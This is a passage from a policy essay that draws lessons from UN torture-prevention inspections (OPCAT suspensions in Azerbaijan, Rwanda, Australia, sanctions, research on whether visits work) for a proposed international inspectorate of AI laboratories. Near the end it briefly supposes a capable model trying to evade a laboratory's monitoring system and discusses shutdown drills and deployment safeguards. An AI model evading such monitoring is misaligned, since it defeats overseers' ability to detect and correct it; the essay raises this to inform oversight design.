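| Azerbaijan, September 2014 | Entry to several places of detention and full visits to others, despite promises of unrestricted access | Resumed in April 2015; confidential report to the government |
| Ukraine, May 2016 | Entry to places where inspectors suspected that the security service was holding people | Resumed in September 2016; report published |
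| Rwanda, October 2017 | Full access to some places and private interviews with some detainees | Terminated in 2018 without a report |
| Australia, October 2022 | Entry to prisons in New South Wales and closed mental health units in Queensland | Terminated in February 2023; report published |

Two months after the Azerbaijan suspension, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture set out its procedure in *Obligations of States parties to the Optional Protocol* (2014). It can pause a visit briefly, or leave the country and return later. Before returning, it wants assurances of access that the government has backed with practical measures. Without them, it can terminate the visit and seek a public statement.

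Suspending inspections may have worked as pressure on Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Azerbaijan let the inspectors resume after seven months and Ukraine after four. Some of the team stayed in Azerbaijan for talks, and the team's leader met a deputy foreign minister two days after the inspections stopped.

Rwanda never gave way, and the Subcommittee stopped work there on the fifth day of a seven-day visit, partly because many of the detainees it had interviewed feared reprisals, according to African Eye Report's *Prevention of Torture* (2017). The EastAfrican's *UN rights team, Rwanda disagree* (2017) cites unnamed sources who said that officials had wanted to choose where the Subcommittee went and whom it interviewed, and that the dispute centred on access to Victoire Ingabire, a jailed opposition politician.

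Rwanda's justice minister, Johnston Busingye, called the inspectors' departure "an act of bad faith" and said officials had immediately resolved any technical problems. The government challenged the Subcommittee to say publicly what the obstacles had been. The Subcommittee's secretary declined, citing confidentiality, so the public could not judge which account was right.

AI inspectors should avoid this position by keeping a short record of every refusal, which they could publish without revealing anything they learned in interviews. They would note what they asked for, when they asked, who refused and what reason that person gave. The host could add its own version.

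In July 2018 the Subcommittee said there was "no realistic prospect" of resuming the Rwandan visit within a reasonable time, according to The EastAfrican's *UN anti-torture team cancels Rwanda visit, again*. It later put Rwanda back on its programme for 2026 (UNB, 2025).

Suspending a visit is a hard decision, because detainees in the places that were open to inspectors lose the benefit of the inspectors' advice. But if inspectors carry on, a government can steer them towards its better prisons and later say that it received them. AI inspectors could base the decision on who chose what they saw. If a laboratory closed one floor but let them pick freely from the rest, they could finish the visit and report that the floor was closed. If the laboratory chose the logs and interviewees itself, they should leave.

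Four suspensions in just over 80 visits is a rate of about 5%, and only two visits ended permanently. This is encouraging, but all these states had volunteered for inspection, so the rate is weak evidence of how the United States or China would behave. It also excludes refusals before a visit began and milder obstruction, such as the lack of cooperation that the Subcommittee complained of in Nigeria. An AI treaty would also have far fewer host states than OPCAT has members, so a single refusal could prevent inspectors from visiting most of the important laboratories.

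### Australia: one government agrees and two refuse

Australia ratified OPCAT in December 2017. It postponed its duty to set up an NPM until January 2022 and then obtained an extension to 20 January 2023, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Monitoring places of detention*. It did not postpone its duty to admit the Subcommittee.

The national government runs immigration detention, while the states and territories run the prisons and most police stations and psychiatric hospitals. Article 29 of OPCAT addresses this division of control by applying the treaty to every part of a federal state "without any limitations or exceptions". When the national government ratified the treaty, it therefore promised access to thousands of cells it did not control.

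Four members of the Subcommittee began a 12-day visit to Australia on 16 October 2022. Two days later, staff turned them away from a detention facility in Queanbeyan, New South Wales. The state's corrections minister, Geoff Lee, said that the officers "did the right thing" and that the jail system's purpose was to keep people safe (Taipei Times, 2022). Health authorities in Queensland said they would not let the inspectors into mental health wards that held people under treatment orders or facing criminal charges.

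The Australian Government later said that state legislation had restricted physical access to these units in Queensland. Neither state described the kind of urgent, temporary emergency that OPCAT accepts as grounds for an objection. Under general treaty law, a country also cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty.

Other parts of Australia were more cooperative, and the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture entered immigration detention centres and places of detention in the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory. But it reported that it had seen only federal immigration detention in New South Wales, and that long delays elsewhere had undermined its confidence in its findings.

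On 23 October the team suspended the visit. Its leader, Aisha Shujune Muhammad, called the obstruction "a clear breach" of the treaty and blamed disagreements within Australia, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022). She said that four years after ratifying the treaty, Australia had still not passed a national law to implement it.

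The Subcommittee terminated the visit in February 2023. Australia could not promise unrestricted access within a reasonable time, according to the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services' *NPM Joint statement* (2024). The deadline for a complete NPM had passed the month before, while the national government and several states were still arguing about who should pay for it. That dispute helps explain the missing NPM but not the refusals, since letting four visitors into a prison costs very little.

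Australia has since fixed part of the problem. Victoria passed a law on Subcommittee visits in 2022, and a Queensland law that took effect on 2 June 2023 removed the legal barriers to visits there. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's list of OPCAT legislation includes no equivalent from New South Wales. The national government says it looks forward to future visits, but the Subcommittee has not announced a new one.

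Australia's national layer is still incomplete. In August 2025 the Australian NPM (2025) described progress as "stalled" and reported that New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland had not nominated any inspection bodies. About three-quarters of Australians live in these states. UN Geneva nevertheless listed Australia among five countries that established NPMs in 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *20 years of OPCAT* reports that the three states were still missing from the NPM at the treaty's twentieth anniversary. A country can therefore be counted as having an NPM even when the NPM doesn't cover the states where most of its people live.

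Article 29 settled who was responsible under international law, but it did not direct the officers at Queanbeyan to let inspectors in. An AI treaty would need the same clause, plus a national law that overrides conflicting state law and requires companies to admit inspectors. Before joining, each government should also check its other laws for barriers like Queensland's. For example, American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so a laboratory might have legal grounds to deny international inspectors access to its weights. A trial visit to one site in each state or province would reveal such problems before anything important depended on access.

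### The one formal sanction

Article 16(4) of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* provides the only formal sanction against an uncooperative state. The Subcommittee can ask the Committee against Torture to make a public statement or publish a confidential report. The Committee must hear the state's views first, and a majority of its members must agree.

The threat seems to have worked once, in 2017, when the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture first discussed a state with the Committee under this article. The unnamed state dealt with the immediate concerns and agreed to publish its own report, so the Committee took no further action.

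The Subcommittee visited Nicaragua in May 2014, but the government kept the report secret and refused to say what it had done about the recommendations. In 2022 it also refused a second visit planned for 2023, according to Confidencial's *UN subcommittee against torture blocked from Nicaragua* (2022). On 29 November 2022 the two UN bodies issued a joint statement and published the 2014 report. Scoop's *Nicaragua* (2022) reported that this was the first time they had acted together against an uncooperative state.

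Publicity was unlikely to change the Nicaraguan government's position. Within about a year, the government had refused to cooperate with six UN human rights bodies and had dismissed the Committee against Torture as an "echo chamber for imperialist rhetoric", according to ISHR's *UN anti-torture bodies condemn Nicaragua, after it dodges six UN reviews* (2022). The report was also eight years old, but the chair of the Subcommittee hoped that it would still help people working in Nicaragua. This is plausible, since prison conditions often change slowly. An eight-year-old report on an AI laboratory would have little practical use, because AI laboratories change much faster.

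Another weakness of the sanction is that the Subcommittee can threaten to publish a report only if it has one. A government that never lets inspectors in therefore risks only a critical statement. AI inspectors would need a sanction that does not depend on what they have already seen. For example, member states could agree not to buy models from any laboratory that has refused a visit.

### Russia leaves the European system

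According to the Dutch database, no state had withdrawn from OPCAT by July 2026. Russia has left the European system. In 2025 it denounced the convention that gives the CPT its right to visit, though inspectors had not gone there since 2021. Russia never joined OPCAT, and the CPT says that no independent outside body can now monitor places of detention in Russia.

Russia's departure also shows a drawback of confidential reports, since most of what inspectors found there is still secret. An AI treaty could have the inspectorate publish its past reports on any state that withdraws, with security details removed. Governments would then have something to lose by leaving. Some might refuse to join on these terms, but a government that objects to this clause in particular is probably already thinking about how it would leave.

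Under article 33 of OPCAT, a state's withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice, and its earlier obligations survive. A year's notice would also be useful for AI, because inspectors could visit every laboratory in the country one last time and tell other governments which risks were still unresolved. But a laboratory could train a new model in that year, and the other members would know little about it once the inspectors had gone. They would have to rely on chip records, electricity data and their own intelligence agencies.

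Formal withdrawal is rare because governments have quieter options. They can remain members but abolish the national body, as Kyrgyzstan did, or stop answering letters, as Nicaragua did.

### What could persuade governments and companies

OPCAT offers governments very little for joining beyond some reputational benefit, expert advice and possibly a small grant. Those that stay out lose no trade or technology. An AI treaty could offer more, because laboratories depend on chips, customers and government permission.

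In June 2026 the United States showed how strong such levers can be. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

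For 19 days, one government department kept a leading laboratory's best models off the market. No international inspectorate would have comparable power. The Subcommittee could not get into a prison in Queanbeyan even though a treaty gave it the right to enter, and an AI inspectorate refused entry in the same way could only complain to the host government.

The Commerce Department could tell a laboratory to admit inspectors or lose permission to release its models, but it could also use the same power to forbid the laboratory from showing foreigners anything. The June action is good evidence that Washington can compel AI companies but no evidence that it wants international inspections.

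Licensing is the most direct way for a country that has joined to make companies accept inspections. The government could make regular inspections a condition of training or releasing a large model, and a company that shut out inspectors would lose its licence. The rules would have to be public, so that companies knew what they had to do and ministers could not use inspections to punish a company they disliked.

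**Market access** rules can reach companies whose own government has stayed out. The EU can already order a model off its market, and it could require an inspection before letting one on. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids members to trade certain chemicals with non-members. Fear of losing business helped persuade American chemical companies to support ratification in 1997.

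A laboratory could respond by selling elsewhere or by using its best model only internally, where a foreign market has little influence. Its home government might also retaliate.

Restricting **chip supply** would affect internal models too, because a laboratory needs chips whether or not it sells anything. Exporting countries could allow sales of advanced chips only to companies that admit inspectors. But the United States controls much of this supply chain and would have to take part. China also makes its own chips, and restricting its supply would give it another reason to make more. The policy also wouldn't affect chips that a laboratory had already installed.

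Insurance looks like a weaker incentive. An insurer could charge less to a laboratory that admitted inspectors and fixed the problems they found. The discount would matter only if courts could make the laboratory pay for harm its models caused. The worst disasters would also exceed what any insurer could pay, so premiums would reflect ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Insurers might still help with routine matters such as security, which they already ask their customers about.

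Reciprocity is most likely to persuade both the United States and China to accept inspections, because each would like to know whether the other's laboratories can keep control of their models and stop thieves from copying them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors outside each other's missile factories for a similar reason.

The two governments could begin with something less sensitive than model weights. An international team might visit one laboratory in each country in the same month, with the same number of inspectors and the same questions. It could ask who can shut down a model, how staff report incidents, and whether anyone checks that monitoring is switched on. Both sides would learn something about a shared danger without seeing how the other trains its models.

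If visits were reciprocal and China suspended one, the United States would probably suspend the matching visit, and a local dispute like the one at Queanbeyan could end inspections in both countries. The treaty should allow a few weeks to resolve a refusal before the other side may respond.

### Starting with the willing

Governments that want inspections could go ahead without the United States and China. OPCAT took effect with only 20 members, and support for Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier AI suggests there might be enough interest for a similar start.

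The first members would have something to inspect even if the United States and China stayed out. Britain could open Google DeepMind to inspectors, France could open Mistral, and other countries could admit them to data centres that American companies rent or own. Inspectors would learn which records to ask for and how long a visit takes. If a serious accident later persuaded the United States or China to join, a trained team and a tested set of rules would be ready.

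An obvious objection to a treaty without the United States and China is that it would miss the main laboratories. Suppose the world has ten frontier companies, six in the United States and China and one in each of four other countries. If all four of those countries joined, the treaty would cover four of the six host states but only 40% of the companies, and probably a smaller share of the most capable models. Inspectors visiting an American company's London office might find salespeople and a few researchers while the important decisions were being made in California.

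OPCAT's growth gives little reason to expect the states still outside it to join. Dozens of states have joined in the 20 years since it took effect, but the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia have not even signed it.

The comparison with OPCAT also makes a small AI treaty look more effective than it would be. OPCAT can protect detainees in a member state even if other states stay out. When Bangladesh joined in 2025, for example, people in its prisons stood to benefit whatever China did. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, can harm people in countries that had no part in making it, so careful inspection in Paris would do little to protect the French from an accident at an uninspected laboratory abroad.

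Drafters might delay the treaty's entry into force until the main host states had ratified it. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. Under the same rule, any named country could block an AI treaty by not ratifying it.

It would be better to start small and let laboratories join before their governments do. An American company could sign an agreement with the international inspectorate, admit its teams and publish their findings, much as Anthropic has given METR's staff access to its internal tools. The company could still end the agreement after an unwelcome report, so customers and member governments should ask it to commit for several years and to accept an automatic announcement if it withdraws. The US government might forbid the visits, but it would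 then have to explain why a willing American company could not let inspectors in.

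## Judging whether the visits prevent harm

A company asked to admit inspectors could fairly ask what inspections have achieved elsewhere. The best evidence on torture prevention comes from a 2016 book by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley of Oxford Brookes University, who concluded that prevention works and that visits contribute to it. But the measures most closely linked to less torture were police routines in the first hours after an arrest, such as letting the suspect see a lawyer.

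### Sixteen countries over 30 years

The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned and paid for the research. Carver explained in a blog post, which shares the book's title, *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, that the researchers took the job only after APT guaranteed their independence. A team of more than 20 people studied 16 countries, from Norway to Ethiopia, over the years 1985 to 2014. They treated each country in each year as one observation, for a total of 480 (16 × 30), and tested 66 preventive measures. These observations carry less information than 480 independent ones would, because a country's police usually change little from one year to the next.

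Torture is hard to measure because it happens in secret. Governments also tend to start recording it when they decide to stop it, so a reforming country can look worse than one that keeps no records. Researchers call this the human rights information paradox. One existing index made torture look much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia, according to *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018), a former UN Subcommittee vice-chair's critique of the book.

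Carver and Handley devised their own score, which runs from 0 to 5. A country gets 0 to 3 points for how often torture occurs, one more if it occurs throughout the country, and one more if the methods are especially severe. The team checked annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews. Colleagues reviewed each researcher's scores, paying most attention to years in which a score changed.

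They gave each preventive measure 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it met international standards, and scored law and practice separately. If medical examinations were always compromised, for example because police officers sat in on them, the country scored 0 for practice, the same as if it had no examinations. It scored 2 only if examinations were almost always independent.

### Safeguards had the strongest link

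The table shows the results for the four groups of measures in practice.

| Group | Examples | Link to less torture |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Using only official places of detention, telling the family, access to a lawyer and a doctor | Strongest; the only group whose link nearly always held after allowing for democracy, conflict, wealth and population |
| Prosecution | Investigating allegations, convicting torturers, refusing amnesties | Second strongest when considered alone |
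| Monitoring | Interviewing detainees, publishing reports, leaving monitors free from sanctions | Moderate when considered alone |
| Complaints bodies | Investigating complaints, referring cases to prosecutors | Weak when considered alone; no detectable preventive effect overall |

Laws had much weaker links to torture than practice did. The absence of unofficial detention had the strongest link of any single measure. Carver's *Detention safeguards* reports that police in Kyrgyzstan got around both the safeguards and the monitors by not taking people into official custody straight away.

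The United Kingdom is the clearest success. A 1984 law gave suspects automatic access to a free lawyer in every police station and required police to record interviews. Carver considers this law the decisive step in almost eliminating torture from the criminal justice system. Turkey introduced new safeguards from 1999 and torture fell sharply, but it rose again when the authorities began to neglect the safeguards.

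The evidence for visits is weaker. When the researchers looked at monitoring alone, it had a moderate link to less torture. But democratic countries may have both more monitors and less torture, and the link did not reliably hold once the analysis accounted for such differences. APT nevertheless wrote that the findings show monitoring bodies have "a clear effect on reducing torture". It also acknowledged that the study did not set out to evaluate OPCAT's bodies, and that only two of the countries had a working NPM for any part of the period. The study therefore can't show whether OPCAT's two layers work.

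Carver points out that complaints bodies may still help individuals obtain a remedy, even if their findings do not deter the police from torturing future suspects.

### Do the measures work separately?

Petersen praised the research but objected to ranking the measures, because each may depend on the others. A medical examination achieves little if the court ignores the doctor's report, and detainees will not complain if guards punish them for it.

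Monitors may also deserve some of the credit that the analysis gave to safeguards. Suppose police start recording every interview on monitors' recommendation, and torture falls. An analysis that compares only places with similar recording practices will attribute the whole fall to the recordings. Petersen noted that monitoring had improved more than any other group of measures while torture was falling, and asked whether monitoring had helped to improve detention practice.

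Carver and Handley replied that their multiple regression, which estimates the effects of several measures at once, had examined how the measures interact. Such a regression can separate the measures' effects, but it shows whether two of them work better together only if the researchers add terms for the combination, and the reply mentions none. Carver and Handley accepted that monitors can prompt new safeguards, but argued that the safeguards still have most of the effect and that a government can introduce them without monitors, as Britain did. They added that if everything interacts with everything else, reformers have a long list of measures and no way to choose among them.

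This is a good answer for a police chief deciding what to change, but a government deciding whether to pay for inspectors needs to know how often they lead to safeguards that would not otherwise exist. Carver and Handley found that many improvements in safeguards began in monitors' reports, but they did not analyse what happened to monitors' recommendations in general.

Petersen also thought that averaging across countries had hidden a success in Georgia, where torture fell sharply after weekly visits to police stations in some areas. Petersen compared this to mixing one cup of boiling water with 15 cups at 20°C, which gives a mixture at only 25°C and no sign that one cup had been boiling. Carver and Handley replied that Georgia's better monitoring had received higher scores and that the book discusses it in detail. Georgia was also promoting an anti-torture law and educating officials and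 the public at the time, so the visits may not explain the whole fall.

The torture score involves judgements that can hide important changes. Petersen calculated that a few cases of severe torture across a whole country score 3 (1 + 1 + 1), the same as routine but less severe torture in half the country (3 + 0 + 0). Carver and Handley defended the simple scale, arguing that researchers could not have applied a finer one consistently.

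### Comparing OPCAT members with other countries

Later research has not established that joining OPCAT reduces abuse. *Influence of international commitments against torture on prison indicators* (Nichele and Ferreira, 2022) compared prison statistics from members and non-members between 2003 and 2019. Most differences were not statistically significant, but members had significantly higher rates of prison suicide and of deaths from external causes.

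Nichele and Ferreira's comparison is poor evidence that OPCAT does harm. They compared simple averages, without allowing for wealth or for each country's prison conditions before it joined. About 77% of European countries had joined, compared with 18% in South-East Asia, so the comparison is partly between regions. Members may also record suicides more honestly.

Comparing members with non-members is also a weak test of inspection. Chang (2018), in *Another Empty Promise?*, found that about a third of members had not set up the NPM they had promised. Violating human rights did not deter governments from joining, so membership is poor evidence of a government's intentions.

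Heintze (2025), in *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates*, takes a more promising approach by looking at what NPMs do. Heintze has collected 718 of their annual reports to measure how often they visit and whether governments obstruct them. The working paper describes the data and hypotheses but gives no results yet. Heintze notes that little research has examined whether NPM visits improve the treatment of detainees, and that the effect appears smaller than expected.

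Heintze also expects the Subcommittee to visit countries with worse records more often. If it does, a simple comparison would find more abuse in the countries with more visits, even if the visits did not cause it. An AI inspectorate that visited the riskiest laboratories first would be hard to evaluate for the same reason.

An NPM's report has clearly helped a prisoner in at least one case. Germany's NPM criticised random strip searches at Straubing prison, and Peter Roth, a prisoner there, used its report as evidence before the European Court of Human Rights. In 2020 the court awarded Roth €12,000.

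### Less torture and more planted evidence in Mexico

Mexico provides stronger evidence about safeguards, though not about visits. Judges there used to rely on case files assembled by police and prosecutors, which often contained confessions obtained by torture. From 2008, Mexico moved in stages to a system with stricter rules of evidence, in which an independent judge supervises the investigation.

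*Institutionalized Police Brutality* (2020), by Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez, used a large survey of prisoners to study how a reform affected abuse. The date and place of each arrest helped separate the reform's effect from other changes. Magaloni and Rodriguez concluded that such reforms can restrain abuse even when the state faces a serious criminal threat.

*Fabricated justice* (2026) agrees that the reform reduced torture for confessions, but finds that police turned to fabricating evidence to get convictions because they still lacked the skills to investigate crimes properly. Police and prosecutors said in interviews that the reforms had left them feeling powerless, according to *Mexico’s Rule of Law Reforms, Declines in Torture*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre. Counting only torture would have made the reform look like a success, because it would have missed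 the fabricated evidence.

### Safeguards inside a laboratory

No comparable study of AI laboratories exists, so applying these findings to them requires inference. The evidence suggests that a laboratory's daily practices may matter more than what happens during an inspector's visit. The inspector's main job during a visit would be to check that the safeguards work and that staff use them.

The British safeguards apply automatically at every arrest. A laboratory could have software that blocks a new model until its safety tests are complete, turns on monitoring automatically, and requires a second person's approval to copy the weights. These safeguards would operate hundreds of times between visits. Inspectors would look at how often staff had overridden them and why. They could use Carver and Handley's strict scoring and give full credit only for a safeguard that staff almost never bypass.

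Several of the detention safeguards also bring in an outsider, such as a lawyer, a doctor or a relative. Most laboratories have no such outsider present when a team decides to use a new model. Resident evaluators, such as the METR staff now working inside Anthropic, could fill this role if the laboratory had to consult them before each important deployment. They would then be more like the duty lawyer at a police station than a visiting prison inspector.

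A deployment missing from the laboratory's register is like unofficial detention, because safeguards that start with registration do not protect anyone from it. Inspectors should therefore look for unregistered deployments before examining how well the laboratory handles registered ones.

Laboratories also need to make the safe course practical. Ricardo Sunga, who researched the Philippines for Carver and Handley, wrote that "torture is a shortcut, a substitute for good police work". Torture rose in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan after the Soviet collapse, when both lost many trained investigators. An engineer who must wait three weeks for a safety test when the launch is in two has a similar reason to take a shortcut. Inspectors should therefore ask whether the testing team has enough people and computing power.

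An important weakness of the comparison is that nobody knows how reliably a monitoring system would catch a capable model that was trying to evade it, whereas people have long experience of what a lawyer can do in a police station. A laboratory could therefore use all its safeguards faithfully and still be unsafe.

### What to count

*Evaluating national preventive mechanisms* (Carver and Handley, 2020) distinguishes an inspection body's performance from its impact. An AI inspectorate could perform well, making every planned visit and publishing every report on time, without making any laboratory safer. The following outcomes would be better evidence of its impact.

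| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | Count them by severity, per 1,000 deployments | Better reporting looks like more harm |
| Unreported internal deployments | Compare the register with computing bills and access logs | Teams may relabel deployments as experiments |
| Use before testing is complete | Check dates in a random sample of deployments | The laboratory may shorten the tests |
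| Failed safeguards | Plant known violations and hold surprise shutdown drills | Staff may learn to recognise the exercises |

Mexico's experience is a reason to measure several outcomes together. If the number of untested deployments falls while the number of "experiments" triples, the inspections have probably changed what deployments are called more than they have reduced the risk.

The information paradox would also affect the incident count. Suppose a laboratory has 100 violations in the year before inspections begin and detects 20 of them. The next year it has 60 violations but detects 42, because monitoring has improved and staff are less afraid to speak up. Recorded violations have more than doubled, although the true number has fallen by 40%.

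Planted violations can help correct for this. If monitoring caught 20% of them in the first year and 70% in the second, evaluators could estimate the true totals as 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 and 42 ÷ 0.7 = 60. This works only if the planted violations are about as hard to detect as real ones. If they are easier, the estimates will be too low.

Evaluators should therefore not treat a rise in reported problems during the first year or two as a failure. They should treat it as good news only if a separate measure, such as the planted violations, shows that detection has improved.

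### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

The most important purpose of AI inspections would be to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether inspections work. Suppose each of ten laboratories has a 1% chance of causing one each year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If inspections halved the risk, it would be 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore likely whether or not the inspections work.

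Even with no catastrophe in those 50 laboratory-years, evaluators could say with 95% confidence only that the annual risk per laboratory was below about 6%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1%, they would need about 300 laboratory-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years with ten laboratories. Both the models and the risk would have changed greatly by then. The absence of a catastrophe might also mean only that models were not yet capable of causing one, which was METR's main reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

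A single catastrophe would justify investigating what inspectors had seen and missed, but it would not prove that inspections had failed, since they might have prevented other catastrophes.

Evaluators therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as untested deployments, and assume that reducing them also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This assumption is unproven, but it is reasonable where investigators can trace a plausible path from these events to a catastrophe. Carver and Handley had an advantage because they could try to measure torture itself.

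### Introducing inspections in stages

AI inspections could start in stages, as Mexico's reform did, which would let evaluators test their effect. An inspectorate would probably not have enough staff to start everywhere at once, so it could draw lots to decide the order. Of ten companies, five could receive visits from the first year and five from the third. Evaluators would measure the same outcomes at all ten from the start.

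Suppose staff at both groups of companies use 12% of new models before testing is complete. After two years the figure is 5% at the inspected companies and 9% at the others. It fell by seven percentage points at the inspected companies, but it also fell by three at the others, perhaps because testing software became faster. The estimated effect of the inspections is the difference, four percentage points.

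Drawing lots matters because companies that volunteer first are probably more careful already, and those that inspectors choose first are probably riskier. It also lets evaluators calculate how likely the result would be by luck alone. There are 252 ways to choose five companies out of ten, so if inspections had no effect, the chance that the five inspected companies would be the five that improved most is 1 in 252. With six companies, three in each group, the chance is 1 in 20. A trial with so few companies could detect a large effect but would easily miss a modest one.

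Evaluators could learn more by also randomizing within companies. Inspectors might examine access to weights in a randomly chosen half of a company's teams and monitoring in the other half, then check whether each half improved most on the subject inspected there. However, teams talk to one another, so some of the benefit would spread to the other half and make the visits look less effective than they were.

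The uninspected companies would know that their turn was coming and might improve early, which would also make the measured effect too small. The evaluators would also have to collect data from these companies, which is itself a kind of inspection. They should therefore rely on automatic records and a few planted violations. Unless they discover an urgent danger, they should give the companies no advice until their visits begin.

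If the inspectorate has evidence of a serious risk at a laboratory, it should visit immediately and leave that laboratory out of the experiment's main comparison. A lottery can set the order of the other visits, since some companies would have to wait anyway and a lottery is at least as fair as visiting the most cooperative first.

### Repeating the judgement blind

Some outcomes need human judgement, such as whether a laboratory had a good reason to override a safeguard. Inspectors who recommended a change may be inclined to see improvement afterwards. To guard against this, evaluators could remove company names, dates and model versions from records made before and after the visits, then shuffle the records. Reviewers who took no part in the visits would then grade each record without knowing which period it came from.

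A second group of reviewers should grade the same records without seeing the first group's grades. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two groups that each rate 90% of records as satisfactory would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance and would suggest that the grading rules were too vague. Agreement of 97% would close most of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

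A simple scale would help because reviewers are more likely to agree on whether staff never, sometimes or nearly always followed a rule than on whether a laboratory deserves 63 or 68 out of 100. Carver and Handley defended their own scale for the same reason.

The inspectorate should not evaluate its own visits. It could pay independent researchers to do so and guarantee their freedom to publish, as APT did for Carver and Handley. Before the first visit, the researchers should announce which outcomes they will measure and how large an improvement would count as a success. Otherwise, the inspectorate or a company that disliked the visits could pick whichever figures supported its case.
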